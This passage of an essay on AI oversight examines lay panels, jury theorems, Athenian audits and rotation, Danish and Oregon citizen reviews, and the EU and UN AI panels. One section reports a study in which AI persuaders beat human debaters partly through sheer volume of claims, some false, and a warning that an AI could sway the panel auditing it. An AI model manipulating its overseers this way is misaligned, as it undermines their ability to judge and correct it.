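The condition that usually fails is independence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), secret voting is not enough to secure it, because voters have often heard the same evidence and learned to think about it in the same way. Suppose a panel relies on a single briefing about an AI model. Four times in five the briefing is sound, and each member has a 65 per cent chance of judging correctly. When it is misleading, that chance falls to 15 per cent. Each member is therefore right 55 per cent of the time overall. With 101 members, the majority is right about 80 per cent of the time, and increasing the panel to 501 members barely changes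 this, because a misleading briefing misleads most members at once.

Discussion makes this problem both better and worse. When members exchange what they know, each has more to go on, but their judgements also become more alike. Members therefore have more to gain from discussion if they start with different sources, and a panel that hears only from the developer has little to exchange. (How a panel should weigh testimony it cannot check is a separate problem.)

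Athens came closest to Condorcet's conditions with ostracism, a vote to exile one man for ten years. Citizens wrote down the name of the person they most wanted to expel, without official candidates or formal speeches. Ober interprets this as a way to combine many independent guesses about who was most dangerous to the city. In about 417 BC the vote produced a surprising result, perhaps because the two most likely targets had colluded, and the Athenians never ostracised anyone again.

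### Diversity and ability

Condorcet's voters choose between answers supplied to them, so his theorem does not cover how a group finds new ones. A 2004 theorem by the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page comes closer to doing so, because the members of their groups improve one another's answers. Hong and Page summed it up as "diversity trumps ability". Shalizi found Page's work "incredibly suggestive" given the Athenians' fondness for lotteries.

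An example adapted from *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) shows how people can pool what they know. A problem has four possible answers, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points. Ann can improve a 1 to a 2 and a 3 to a 4, but she cannot improve a 2. Ben can only improve a 2 to a 3, and Cleo can only improve a 1 to a 2. If each starting answer is equally likely, Ann averages 3 points and the others 2.75, so Ann is the best individual. But Ann and Ben together reach 4 from any starting answer, because each can improve answers that the other cannot.

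Hong and Page imagined a pool with unlimited copies of every type of problem solver. In a large enough pool, the best individuals are all copies of the same solver, so a group of them gets stuck exactly where one would. A large enough random group almost certainly includes a different type of solver who can get past that point, so it does better than the group of best individuals.

The political theorist Hélène Landemore has made the theorem central to her case for democracy. She argues that groups make better decisions when their members think differently, and that large, inclusive groups have more of this variety. Nobody can tell in advance which ways of thinking a future problem will require, so she favours choosing decision-makers by lot.

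In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson calls Hong and Page's arguments "fundamentally flawed" and gives a counterexample to the theorem as they first stated it. Suppose two different answers are each worth 2 points, Ben always replaces the first with the second, and Cleo always changes it back. Ann cannot improve either. Once the group reaches one of these answers, it alternates between them forever and does no better than Ann alone. A rule that no two answers may have the same value repairs the theorem, but Thompson considers the repaired version trivial. Other scholars have replied to her, mostly about the computer simulations that accompanied the theorem.

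Romaniega develops the charge that the theorem is trivial. It assumes that nobody ever makes an answer worse, that no individual can always reach the best answer, and that somebody can always improve any other answer, so proving that a varied group beats the best individual takes only a few more lines. The assumption about copies is also odd, because a hundred real experts would divide the work between them. Under assumptions he finds more realistic, ability beats variety. He overstates at least one point when he writes that, in the example above, a group without Ann cannot outperform her. On his own figures, Ben and Cleo together average 3.25 points, compared with her 3.

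The modest claim that remains is that adding someone who sees what the experts miss can help more than adding another expert who thinks as they do. It does not follow that 100 people drawn by lot will do better than specialists. Members of a real panel can make an answer worse, for instance by talking others out of a correct one. They may also disagree about what counts as an improvement, whereas everyone in Hong and Page's model ranks the answers in the same order.

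### What many people know about AI, and what few know

The value of a lot-drawn panel on AI depends partly on how many people know the relevant facts, because the panel may include no one from a small group. If 1 per cent of the public has lost work because of AI, a panel of 100 has a 63 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If the share is 5 per cent, the chance is over 99 per cent. But if 500 people in a country of 50 million know how a model performed in a developer's internal safety tests, the chance that the panel includes any of them is about 0.1 per cent.

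Many of the harms that AI causes in everyday use are like the first case. A teacher can see which skills pupils stop practising when they use a chatbot, a nurse knows which automated warnings the ward ignores, and a translator knows how much agencies now pay. No company has all of this information, and the people who have it usually lose little by sharing it. A panel that brings them together resembles a tribe's delegation to the Council. But some harms are invisible to everyone on the spot. If a hiring system is slightly biased, each applicant sees only one rejection, and finding the pattern takes records of thousands of decisions. People can also be wrong about causes. A worker who has lost her job may not know whether AI was the reason, and if everyone has read the same news stories, they will err in the same direction.

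Views on risk are even more widely spread, since everyone has an opinion about how much danger they would accept for a given benefit. But the question of how much to accept probably has no correct answer, and Condorcet's theorem applies only to questions that have one. Hong and Page's theorem does not apply either, because people disagree about which outcomes are better. The case for a panel here is that it can show how a cross-section of the public weighs the risks after hearing the evidence.

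Training methods, internal test results and undiscovered or unrepaired security flaws are at the other extreme. Ober observes that people can profit from hoarding scarce knowledge, such as the formula for Coca-Cola. Poseidippos gained friends and influence by sharing what he knew, but an employee who shared a developer's secrets could lose their job and face a lawsuit. Wider knowledge of a security flaw could also help attackers. Enlarging the panel or improving its mix would do almost nothing to bring such facts out. That takes a legal duty to disclose, protection for employees who come forward, or inspectors with access. The Athenians did not depend on goodwill either. Their naval decree threatened both officials and private citizens with a ruinous fine, although a missing ship is easier to notice than a missing test result.

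Another objection is that even public facts about AI may be too complicated for citizens to judge. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, argues that ancient governments did simpler things than modern ones, so citizens could judge them more easily. Runciman, in his London Review of Books review, says Athenians learned from long experience of public life whom to trust on which subject. The Athenian Council met on about 300 days a year, far more often than any citizens' assembly. Runciman grants that citizens in places like British Columbia have handled difficult questions well when they had time and guidance, but doubts that they would cope if their guides were trying to outwit them.

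Some decisions, such as whether to release a model that could help attackers, require both technical knowledge and a judgment about how much danger is acceptable. A panel could set the acceptable level of danger before technical testers report, so that neither the developer's results nor its hopes for the product would influence the limit.

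## How lay panels question and judge experts

A panel that sets a risk limit, or decides whether a company kept to one, has to get most of its facts from people who know more than its members do. The Athenians had the same problem with ships, buildings, coins and wars. They relied on experts constantly but tried to keep them from governing.

### Experts in Athenian government

In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates describes how the Athenian Assembly took advice. The Athenians sent for builders when they debated a building project and for shipwrights when they debated ships. If a man without the craft tried to advise them, they laughed and shouted until he gave up. But on how to run the city they would listen to anyone, rich or poor, because they did not think it was a subject that only some people had learned.

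The Athenians elected some specialists by show of hands, including their generals and, according to Aristotle, their naval architects. But they left the supervision of shipbuilding to the Council of 500.

Other technical work went to slaves whom the city owned. They served as clerks and accountants and kept the official weights and measures, according to *On the Benefits and Costs of Legal Expertise* (Fleck and Hanssen, 2011). A law of 375/4 BC set out the duties of another public slave, the coin tester. He sat near the bankers in the market and examined silver coins that a buyer and seller disputed. He returned good coins and cut bad ones in two. A trader who refused a coin the tester had approved lost all the goods on display, so the tester's decisions bound citizens even though he could not vote. A tester who cheated got fifty lashes.

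The French historian Paulin Ismard argues in *Democracy's Slaves* (2017) that the Athenians gave specialised work to slaves so that no citizen could turn expertise into political power. The economists Fleck and Hanssen add that slaves who could not build up wealth had little reason to cheat. Convenience may have been as important a reason, since officials left after a year and needed permanent staff. Slavery is indefensible, but a modern state can still separate the job of establishing a fact from the authority to decide what to do about it.

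Any Athenian citizen could bring a *graphē paranomōn*, a prosecution of someone who had proposed an illegal decree to the Assembly. If a court convicted the proposer, it annulled the decree and usually fined him. In 330 BC Aeschines brought such a case against Ctesiphon, who had proposed a gold crown for Demosthenes, and lost so badly that he left Athens. *Accountability and Unaccountability in Athenian Democracy* stresses that citizens who voted in the Assembly or sat on a jury never had to explain their votes. Politicians therefore had a strong reason to be careful about what they proposed, while the citizens who relied on their advice risked no punishment for choosing badly.

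### A trial before several hundred amateurs

Only the litigants instructed jurors in the people's courts. An ordinary citizen brought the charge, and both parties had to speak for themselves. Each found the laws that helped his case, and a clerk read them aloud. Each litigant spoke for a fixed time, measured by a water clock, and produced witnesses, who in later years gave evidence in writing. He could share his time with a friend, but paying someone to plead for him was a crime. Some litigants bought speeches from professional writers, whose trade had a shady reputation, and recited them as their own.

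An Athenian trial took a day at most, and no judge explained the law. The parties could use any leftover time to reply to each other, and jurors sometimes shouted questions, but nobody cross-examined a witness at length as a modern barrister would. After the speeches the jurors voted without discussing the case. If they convicted and the law fixed no penalty, each side proposed one and the jurors chose between the two. Socrates proposed that the city support him for life, and his jury chose the prosecution's proposal, death.

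Such a court could catch a lie if the other side knew about it. If both litigants were wrong about a technical fact, or neither mentioned it, the jurors had no one else to ask. Fleck and Hanssen argue that the Athenians understood this and limited the damage by keeping their laws simple and relying on shared ideas of right conduct, which jurors knew as well as anyone. Disputes over shipping loans were harder, because one voyage could involve many lenders and cargoes. Fleck and Hanssen say the city drew jurors for these cases only from the merchants at its port. But the evidence for merchant juries is thin, and some historians doubt that they existed.

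Fleck and Hanssen use a simple model to compare lay and expert juries. Lay jurors misread the facts with probability m, and experts with a smaller probability e. But there is a chance b that the experts weigh costs differently from the public, and in that case the model values their decisions, on average, no more highly than a coin toss. The lay jury does better if

1 − 2m > (1 − b)(1 − 2e).

Suppose lay jurors err 30 per cent of the time and experts 10 per cent. The lay jury is then the better choice only if the chance that the experts' priorities are skewed is above 50 per cent. If good information cuts the lay error rate to 20 per cent, that threshold falls to 25 per cent. The model takes the lay error rate, m, as given, but in practice it depends on who informs the jury. If the only informants are experts with skewed priorities, the jury is likely to inherit the skew.

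### Consensus conferences in Denmark

The Danish Board of Technology, a public body that advised Parliament, tried to give lay people some control over who informed them. It adapted a format that Americans had developed in 1977 for panels of experts to assess medical technologies, as Hendriks (2005) explains in *Lay Citizen Deliberations*. In the Danish version, citizens wrote the verdict. Co-Intelligence Institute's *Consensus Conference* reproduces the Board's own description from 2002, and Blok (2007), in *Experts on public trial*, adds details of the planning. A conference went as follows:

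1. The Board invited, for example, 1,000 randomly chosen adults, and picked about 14 of those who wanted to take part, with a mix of ages, occupations and regions.
2. A planning committee of six to eight specialists approved the introductory material and drew up a list of possible experts.
3. Over two weekends the panel studied the subject, wrote the questions for the conference and helped choose the experts.
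4. On the first day of the three-day public conference, 12 to 15 experts answered the panel's questions.
5. On the second morning the panel questioned individual experts further, and the audience could join in. The panel then worked on its verdict late into the evening, looking for wording that everyone could accept.
6. On the third day the panel presented the verdict. The experts could correct factual errors but could not change the panel's opinions. The Board sent the document to members of Parliament, together with the experts' papers.

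The Board held 22 of these conferences between 1987 and 2002, on subjects from food irradiation to electronic surveillance. After the first, on gene technology, Parliament decided not to fund work on animals in a research programme. After the 1989 conference on irradiation, it rejected the treatment for all foods except dry spices. The Board also credits its conferences with a ban on genetic testing by employers and insurers. The order of events does not prove that the panels caused these decisions. Joss (1998) surveyed and interviewed members of the Danish Parliament for *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*, and concluded that such participation can assist the usual process but should not replace it.

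Blok followed a conference in May 2003 on whether environmental economics, which puts money values on things like clean air, should guide policy. Nine of the 19 experts were economists. The panel called the method a "useful practical tool" but attached conditions, and most of its wording leaned towards the critics. Its verdict repeated some of an environmental sociologist's points almost word for word. She had worked with the economists' survey methods, so they could not dismiss her as an outsider. She also proposed setting the discount rate, the percentage by which economists mark down future costs and benefits for each year of delay, at zero. The economists began to argue with one another about the right rate, and the panel cited their disagreement in its verdict.

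The Board's project coordinator told Blok that the panel lost some respect for the economists because they did not listen to its concerns. Some economists complained afterwards that the citizens would not listen. Blok had no access to the panel's private discussions, so he infers influence from the text of the verdict. His evidence shows that 14 or so lay people could expose a disagreement that specialists would have preferred to treat as a technical detail, but not that the sociologist was right. He also notes that the organisers invited no ecological economists, a rival school with several members in Denmark. The government had already committed to environmental economics, and Parliament's environment group never discussed the verdict.

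### Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review

Voters in the US state of Oregon decide directly on some proposed laws, known as ballot measures. From 2010, the non-profit Healthy Democracy convened panels of about 24 voters, chosen by stratified lottery. Each panel studied one measure, and its verdict went to every registered voter as a one-page statement in the state's official pamphlet.

*Empowering Citizen Deliberation in Direct Democratic Elections*, by Knobloch, Gastil and colleagues, describes the two five-day reviews of 2012. After a day of orientation, each panel heard campaigners for and against the measure rebut each other. On the third day it questioned witnesses it had picked from a list that Healthy Democracy drew up with both campaigns. Both sides then spoke again, and the panel drafted its statement. The panel reviewing a plan to allow private casinos reported as its first finding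 that economists disagreed about the long-term effect on the economy. It opposed the plan by 17 votes to 7.

The researchers found that the testimony, the documents or the text of the measure supported every factual finding. This test would miss an error that all the witnesses shared. The researchers also ran an experiment with 400 voters who had not yet voted or read the statement on a tax measure. One group read the statement, two read other parts of the pamphlet, and the fourth read nothing. On ten factual questions, those who read the statement gave about twice as many correct answers as those who read nothing.

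*Empowering Voters through Better Information* (Gastil, Knobloch and Richards, 2015) evaluated nine reviews in Oregon, Colorado and Arizona. Seven of the panels voted, and four of those agreed with the electorate.

| Year | Measure | Panel | Electorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Longer minimum sentences (Oregon) | 21–3 against | 57% for |
| 2010 | Medical marijuana (Oregon) | 13–11 for | 56% against |
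| 2012 | Company tax refunds to go to schools (Oregon) | 19–5 for | 60% for |
| 2012 | Private casinos (Oregon) | 17–7 against | 71% against |
| 2014 | Open primaries (Oregon) | 14–5 against | 68% against |
| 2014 | Labels on genetically modified food (Oregon) | 11–9 against | 51% against |
| 2014 | Labels on genetically modified food (Colorado) | 11–9 for | 66% against |

The sentencing review is the best evidence that questioning witnesses can change minds. A phone survey that September put statewide support for the measure at 67 to 73 per cent, but only three of the 24 panellists backed it. *Evidence from Oregon shows that Citizens' Initiative Reviews can improve voters' decision-making* (Gastil, 2017) reports that the testimony revealed consequences that even the measure's supporters had not fully considered. Reading the panel's statement doubled the share of voters leaning against the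 measure, though it still passed. The two reviews of food labels are less encouraging. The panels met in the same year and considered much the same question, but split 11–9 in opposite directions. With 20 members on each panel, chance alone could explain the difference, as could different witnesses.

Gastil proposed this kind of review in a book in 2000, so he has a stake in its success, and the panellists themselves gave several of the ratings. The knowledge experiment is stronger evidence because it had a control group. The reviews were also fragile. Only 36 per cent of Oregon voters read the statements in 2014, and Healthy Democracy had by then cut the panels to four days and about 20 members. The commission in charge had no state funding and depended on a non-profit organisation to raise its money, according to a summary from the Oregon Legislature.

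### How jurors handle expert evidence

Sanja Kutnjak Ivković and Valerie Hans interviewed 55 jurors from seven American civil trials for a 2003 article. The jurors had weighed the content of the experts' testimony and also the experts' credentials, motives and clarity.

Credentials seem to matter most when the evidence is hardest to follow. In a 1996 experiment, Joel Cooper and colleagues showed mock jurors a videotaped trial about whether industrial chemicals had made a worker ill. When the worker's expert used highly technical language, jurors found him more convincing if he had strong credentials, but his credentials made little difference when he spoke plainly.

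Bradley McAuliff, Margaret Bull Kovera and Gabriel Nunez (2009) tested whether people could spot bad science. They gave 248 people eligible for jury service a summary of a trial in which an expert described his own study, which had a serious flaw in some versions. Participants rated the study lower when it had no control group, but not when another factor could explain the result or when the experimenter might have biased it. People who miss such flaws in a simple psychology study will probably also miss them in a test of an AI model.

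### Who chooses the experts

A lay panel that cannot check a claim has to judge the person who makes it. In a 2001 article on which experts to trust, the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed clues such as how well an expert answers a rival's objections, whether other experts agree, the expert's credentials and interests, and how often the expert has been right before. Each clue can mislead. A smooth talker may answer objections better than an honest expert, and agreement among ten experts who all rely on the same report is little better evidence than the opinion of one. Track records are the best guide, because a lay person can often see whether a prediction came true even without understanding how the expert made it.

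Aristotle thought lay people could judge some things better than experts. The occupant of a house judges it better than the builder, he wrote, and the guest judges a feast better than the cook. This advantage is limited to faults that show in use. A building can look sound until an earthquake, and an AI model can have dangerous abilities that appear only when somebody knows how to draw them out.

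Because panels depend on witnesses, whoever selects the witnesses can shape the verdict without lying. One remedy is to hear opposing sides, as Athens, Denmark and Oregon all did. In Denmark, rival witnesses exposed a disagreement that the panel would not have found alone. But in an experiment with mock jurors, Levett and Kovera (2008) found that an opposing expert made jurors more sceptical of expert evidence in general, without making them better at telling a sound study from a flawed one. A company with a weak case can exploit this by hiring enough opposing experts to make every expert look unreliable.

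Another remedy is to let the panel call its own witnesses. Panels in Denmark and Oregon chose theirs from a list, but this protects against a one-sided programme only if the list is broad. Members who had never heard of ecological economics would not know to ask for an ecological economist. Under a stronger rule, members could add names, and a paid independent adviser would tell them which schools of thought were missing.

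The American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed a third arrangement, later known as the science court, in the journal *Science* in 1967. He wanted to separate the factual questions in a dispute from the political ones. Advocates for each side would present their evidence and cross-examine each other before a panel of scientists from neighbouring fields who had no stake in the outcome. The panel would publish what it considered established and what remained uncertain, and elected politicians would decide what to do. In 1976 a presidential advisory group recommended testing the idea, but the US government never did.

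Kantrowitz's court would have had no lay members, but a panel drawn by lot could replace the politicians in his plan and work from the court's published findings. The main objection is that facts and values do not separate cleanly. The Danish economists treated the discount rate as a technical matter, though it determines how much harm to future people counts. A judgment that an AI model is "safe enough to test with the public" also mixes facts and values, so the panel would need to be able to send a finding back and ask what the scientists had assumed.

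### When the developer holds the evidence

All these remedies depend on the opposing witness knowing enough to object. The Danish sociologist could learn the economists' methods from published work. A critic of a frontier AI developer usually cannot see the internal test results, and can only point to what the company has left out. Hearing a second, opposing witness does not help if both rely on the company's own report.

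A panel on AI would therefore need the power to require documents and to question the employees who ran the tests, not just the executives who present the results. It would also need a budget to commission tests of the developer's models from a third-party evaluator. The panel should decide what it wants to find out before it hears from the company, as the Danish panels did when they wrote their questions.

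Members may also turn to AI for help. A chatbot can explain a technical report in plain language at any hour and answer questions that a member would be embarrassed to ask in public, but it may be made by the company under review or by a competitor.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, in which participants chatted by text with an AI or human persuader. In the first three, they discussed a political issue and rated their agreement on a scale of 0 to 100 before and after the chat. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for cash prizes. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and AI moved it a further 4.6 points. When 43 of the debaters returned after coaching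 that included practice against the AI, they still trailed it by 4.1 points. In the fourth experiment, AI raised charity donations by 21 pence for each £1 that participants could give or keep, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

The AI's persuasive advantage over the debaters seems to come from volume. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers held it to the debaters' speed and message length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were hardly more likely to suspect lies when more of the claims were false.

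Among participants whom the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. That decline would do little to help a panel that votes at the end of the week in which it used the chatbot. The participants, however, chatted alone, typically for 14 minutes, and heard no opposing case. Panel members would hear other witnesses and one another, which might weaken the effect. Or they might all consult the same system and lean the same way, so that a large majority would reflect one source. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that an AI system with aims of its own could sway the people who audit it, which is a particular danger if the panel is judging the same system that briefs it.

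Some defences are simple. Organisers could give a panel a tool from a supplier with no interest in the verdict, record every conversation and let opposing witnesses check the tool's claims. They could also limit how much the tool writes and how fast, as the Athenians limited speeches with a water clock. A similar limit on AI erased its lead in the experiments. Waiting several weeks between the last briefing and the vote would let some of the persuasion wear off, though members would also forget some of the evidence.

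## How rotation limits capture, and what it costs

A company has more chances to win over an overseer it deals with for years than one it meets for a week. Athens kept its officials' terms short, which limited the chances to win them over but also meant that most left soon after they had learned the job.

### The Athenian term limits

Aristotle describes how terms of office gradually became shorter. The archons, the city's chief magistrates, at first served for life, then for ten years, and finally for one. By the 320s BC, the norm was a single one-year term, though members of the Council of 500 could serve a second. The president of the Council's standing committee served for only a day. The ten commissioners of games, however, served for four years, probably because the great festival they managed took place every fourth year.

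Annual terms meant a handover every year, and the Athenians gave the outgoing Council a reason to finish its work. Councillors normally received a reward after leaving office, but lost it if they did not deliver the warships the Assembly had ordered.

Generals had no such limit, and Pericles held the post for fifteen years in a row. Equality by Lot's *The ancient Greek view on what democracy is* quotes a passage of the *Politics* in which democrats want short terms and no repeats, except in military posts. The need for experience explains both this exception and why these posts were not filled by lottery, since a novice commander can lose an army before anyone can correct his mistakes. To check generals, the Assembly relied instead on its votes on officials' conduct, held about ten times a year. A general who lost one of these votes went back to his command if a court acquitted him.

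### What a short term does to a corrupt bargain

Rotation makes it less profitable to corrupt an overseer. Suppose a company spends F on winning one over, through hospitality and hints of future work, and then gains v a month from lenient treatment. If the overseer stays for T months after that, the effort pays only when

v × T > F.

If F is $60,000 and v is $5,000, the company breaks even after a year. It makes $30,000 from an overseer who stays for 18 months and $300,000 from one who stays for six years. But if a single lenient decision is worth $50 million, as permission to release a new AI model might be, the company recovers the bribe on the first day. Rotation therefore protects better against favours that build up slowly than against one large bribe.

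Rotation also makes the two parties to a corrupt agreement trust each other less. Neither can sue if the other breaks the agreement, so each relies on the other's wish to keep dealing with them, and that wish weakens as the end of the term approaches.

Rotation leaves a panel with less experienced members. If members serve 18-month terms and a third of them leave every six months, the average member has served for nine months. With six-year terms and a third leaving every two years, the average is three years. In both cases the average is half the term, because members are spread evenly between the start and end of their terms.

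Suppose a new member's usefulness grows steadily from nothing to its full level over the first year. Each member then loses the equivalent of six months' work to learning, however long the term is. Suppose also that a company needs two years of regular contact to win someone over. The two panels then compare as follows:

| | 18-month terms | Six-year terms |
|---|---|---|
| Average service | 9 months | 3 years |
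| Average just after a third of the members change | 6 months | 2 years |
| Share of each term lost to learning | One third | One twelfth |
| Members with over two years' contact | None | Two thirds |
| New members needed each year for 60 seats | 40 | 10 |

The best term length depends on whether members learn the job faster than companies can win them over. If learning takes longer, no term length produces members who are both experienced and independent, so the panel must get its experience elsewhere, such as from permanent staff.

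### An experiment with bribery

In 1998 the German federal government ordered regular staff rotation in posts exposed to corruption. To test the idea, Abbink (1999), in *Staff Rotation*, had students at the University of Bonn play firms and officials for 30 rounds. A firm could offer its official up to 9 talers, the game's currency, and paid 2 talers to make an offer. If the official accepted, the experimenter tripled the money, but there was a 0.3 per cent chance that both players would lose all their earnings and drop out.

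The official then made either an honest decision, which gave each player 36 talers, or a corrupt one, which gave the firm 56 and the official 30 but took 3 from each of the other 16 people in the session. After a bribe of 6 talers and a corrupt decision, the firm and the official each ended up with 48 talers, and the other 16 people lost 48 in total. The instructions never mentioned bribery.

An official who cared only about money would have kept the bribe and made the honest decision, and a firm that expected this would have offered nothing. In practice many players cooperated, especially when they stayed together. Abbink compared 18 fixed pairs from an earlier experiment with 54 students whom the computer paired anew each round. With rotation, the average offer fell from 2.93 talers to 1.65, and the share of corrupt decisions fell from 43.3 to 14.3 per cent. Officials who received an offer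 were also less likely to make the corrupt decision in return. The journal version, *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*, appeared in 2004.

Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020), in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, studied officials who had committed to reciprocating bribes. Rotation did not change how many firms offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer corrupt decisions.

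These experiments are good evidence that changing partners weakens a corrupt relationship. They are weaker evidence about a real regulator, because Abbink's players were anonymous, while a company can look up its new inspector and ask others in the industry about them. The decisions also required no skill, so a new official did the job as well as an old one. Abbink acknowledges that the experiment leaves out the drawbacks of rotation, such as the need for training and the loss of familiarity with the work. He also points out that cities have bribed members of the Olympic committee to influence the choice of host, even though the two sides had no further business together.

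### Auditors and plant inspectors

Real auditors and inspectors need years of training, so studies of them come closer to measuring both effects. China makes the partners who sign a listed company's audit step down after five years. In *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?* (2014), Lennox, Wu and Zhang used unusual Chinese data on audit adjustments, the corrections that auditors make to a company's draft accounts before publication. They found better audits in the departing partner's last year and the new partner's first, when corrections were more frequent.

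A new audit partner looks at the work afresh, and the departing partner knows that a colleague will soon read the files. A planned handover can therefore improve an overseer's work before anyone leaves. Corrections are an imperfect measure of that improvement, because they show that the auditor found an error but not how many others remained.

The benefit of rotation may depend on who is available to take over. In *Mandatory audit partner rotation, audit market concentration, and audit quality* (2014), Bandyopadhyay, Chen and Yu followed 273 listed Chinese companies between 2004 and 2011. They found that audits improved in the three years after a change of partner, mostly in provinces where many audit firms competed and legal institutions were weak, but found no improvement where a handful of large firms dominated the market. Few organisations can test frontier AI models, so replacing one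 tester with a colleague who has the same training and employer may change little.

Inspectors seem to become less effective when they return to the same place. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) covers seven years of inspections of medical-device plants. Inspection results generally predicted which plants would later have to recall a product, but they became unreliable as an investigator made more visits to the same plant. The recall rate was 21 per cent higher after an investigator's second visit than after the first, and 57 per cent higher after the third.

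The 57 per cent figure is shaky. The online appendix lists 3,197 first visits and 1,285 second visits, but only 171 third visits. The agency may also have sent the same investigators back to plants it was already worried about, which would raise the recall rate even if the investigators were no less vigilant. Ball and colleagues found the increase whatever the result of the inspection, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

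An investigator on a first visit to a plant may have inspected dozens of others, so the study supports moving skilled people between sites but provides little evidence about replacing them with novices. Regulators of dangerous or complicated industries do much the same, which breaks an inspector's tie to a particular company while keeping the inspector's skills. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant and has long limited each inspector to seven years at one plant. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises America's national banks, usually changes the lead examiner of a large bank about every five years.

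### The EU and UN panels on AI

The European Union and the United Nations each set up a panel of AI experts in 2026. The EU's panel advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI law on general-purpose models, and can alert it to dangerous ones. The UN's panel summarises existing research for governments in a yearly report and does not regulate anyone.

The rules for the EU panel are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), and those for the UN panel are in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

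| | EU panel | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 60 (the maximum) | 40 |
| Term | Two years, renewable with no stated limit | Three years, with no rule on reappointment |
| Nationality | One to three from each EU or associated country where possible; at least four-fifths from these countries | At most two of any nationality |
| Employment by an AI provider | Banned during the term | Allowed, with disclosure |
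| Declarations of interest | Published | Required, with no duty to publish |

Neither panel staggers its terms. The EU's members all joined on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), and anyone who replaces a member serves only the rest of that member's term. The UN's members all serve from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029. When every term ends on the same day, a panel must either lose all its experience at once or reappoint many of the same people.

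The EU panel needed its members' experience early. They had been in office for just over four months when the panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which people had lost control of AI models, as the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* records.

Renewal reduces the loss of experience that short terms cause, but it also weakens the protection against capture. An expert whose term the Commission renewed four times would serve for ten years. Members who want another term also have a reason to please the Commission, which makes the appointments. A single longer term would remove that incentive. The EU could also easily stagger terms by drawing lots to give half the first members three years and the other half two, then making every later term three years. The panel would then never lose all its experienced members at once.

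The UN panel also includes a senior director at Google DeepMind and a principal research scientist at Microsoft, whom the EU rules would exclude because they work for AI companies. Company ties matter less on a panel that only writes reports, although governments may treat its findings as settled. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* questions the panel's independence, partly because of who funds it, and contrasts it with the European Medicines Agency, which publishes its experts' declarations of interests in a searchable database.

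### How many people are qualified

The UN chose the 40 members of its panel from more than 2,600 candidates, so plenty of people want to serve. But fewer people have tested a frontier model or studied one from the inside. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio sits on the EU panel and co-chairs the UN's.

Without renewals, the EU panel would need 300 different people over ten years. Its nationality rules would make this harder, because Malta and Luxembourg, with one member each, would each have to find a new expert every two years. In a country of 50 million, a lay panel of 100 that was fully replaced every six months would need only 2,000 people in a decade. Strict term limits are therefore much easier to sustain on a panel drawn from the public than on a panel of specialists.

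### Movement between developers and their overseers

Specialists who leave an oversight post often have few employers to choose from, and AI developers are among the best-paying. Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, who both sit on the EU panel, used to work at OpenAI. Paul Christiano also worked there, then founded the Alignment Research Center, whose testing team examined OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release. In 2024 he became head of safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute.

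Former employees of a developer know how it runs its tests and where to look for problems, so a regulator that refused to hire them would know less. But they may also have friends at the company, own shares in it or hope to go back. People who leave a regulator to join a developer may have gone easy on it while they were regulators. Rotation does not prevent this and may make it worse, because shorter terms mean more people leave each year and need other work.

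A waiting period stops overseers from going straight to work for the companies they oversaw. Under a 2004 US law, senior bank examiners cannot take paid work with a bank they examined until one year after they leave the government. The EU ban on working for an AI provider applies only during a member's term, so a member could join a developer the day after their term ends.

A waiting period burdens people more when they serve short terms. A one-year ban makes up 40 per cent of the whole commitment after an 18-month term, compared with 14 per cent after a six-year term. Some specialists would refuse to serve unless the government paid them during the ban. Lay members would lose little, because few of them would have worked for a developer anyway, and a job offer to one of them would look suspicious.

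### Which tasks suit short terms

Short terms suit decisions about how much risk is acceptable. Members can learn what they need for one decision in weeks, and their judgement about danger does not depend on years of service. The developer has much to gain from influencing them, so each panel should make one decision, or a few, and then disband. Short terms also suit judging a company's past conduct, if investigators have already gathered the evidence. Athens used new jurors for each day's trials.

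Testers need long careers because they have to learn how to draw out abilities that a model does not readily show and recognise when a developer's results look wrong. Limiting their time with any one company would therefore suit this work better than limiting their careers. With five to eight frontier developers, a tester who moved every three years could work for 15 to 24 years without returning to the same one. Developers would object that a tester who had just left a competitor might carry its secrets, so the testers' employer would need strict confidentiality rules.

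The pace of AI development weakens the case for very long postings. Some of what a tester learned about a model three years ago no longer applies, so a tester who moves to another developer loses less useful knowledge than an inspector who leaves a nuclear plant, where the same reactor may run for decades.

A lay panel that sits for a week also cannot track what each company promised and whether it honored those promises, so permanent staff have to keep the records and brief each new panel. These staff may then become more powerful than the members, and a company may gain more from influencing the staff than the panel. On the EU panel, the AI Office helps run the secretariat and can refuse the members' requests for information from developers. A panel chosen by lot would depend less on its staff if it could read the full files of earlier panels, question former members and dismiss its own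 secretary.

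## The Athenian audit of officials

Athens examined its officials before they took office, checked their accounts ten times during their term, and examined them again as they left. The final examination was possible because almost every official left on a known date. The ten treasurers of Athena, for example, looked after the goddess's statue and the money in her temple, and got their posts by lot. The law reserved these posts for the richest class, but Aristotle reports that in his day even a poor man took office if the lot fell on him.

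### Before and during the year of office

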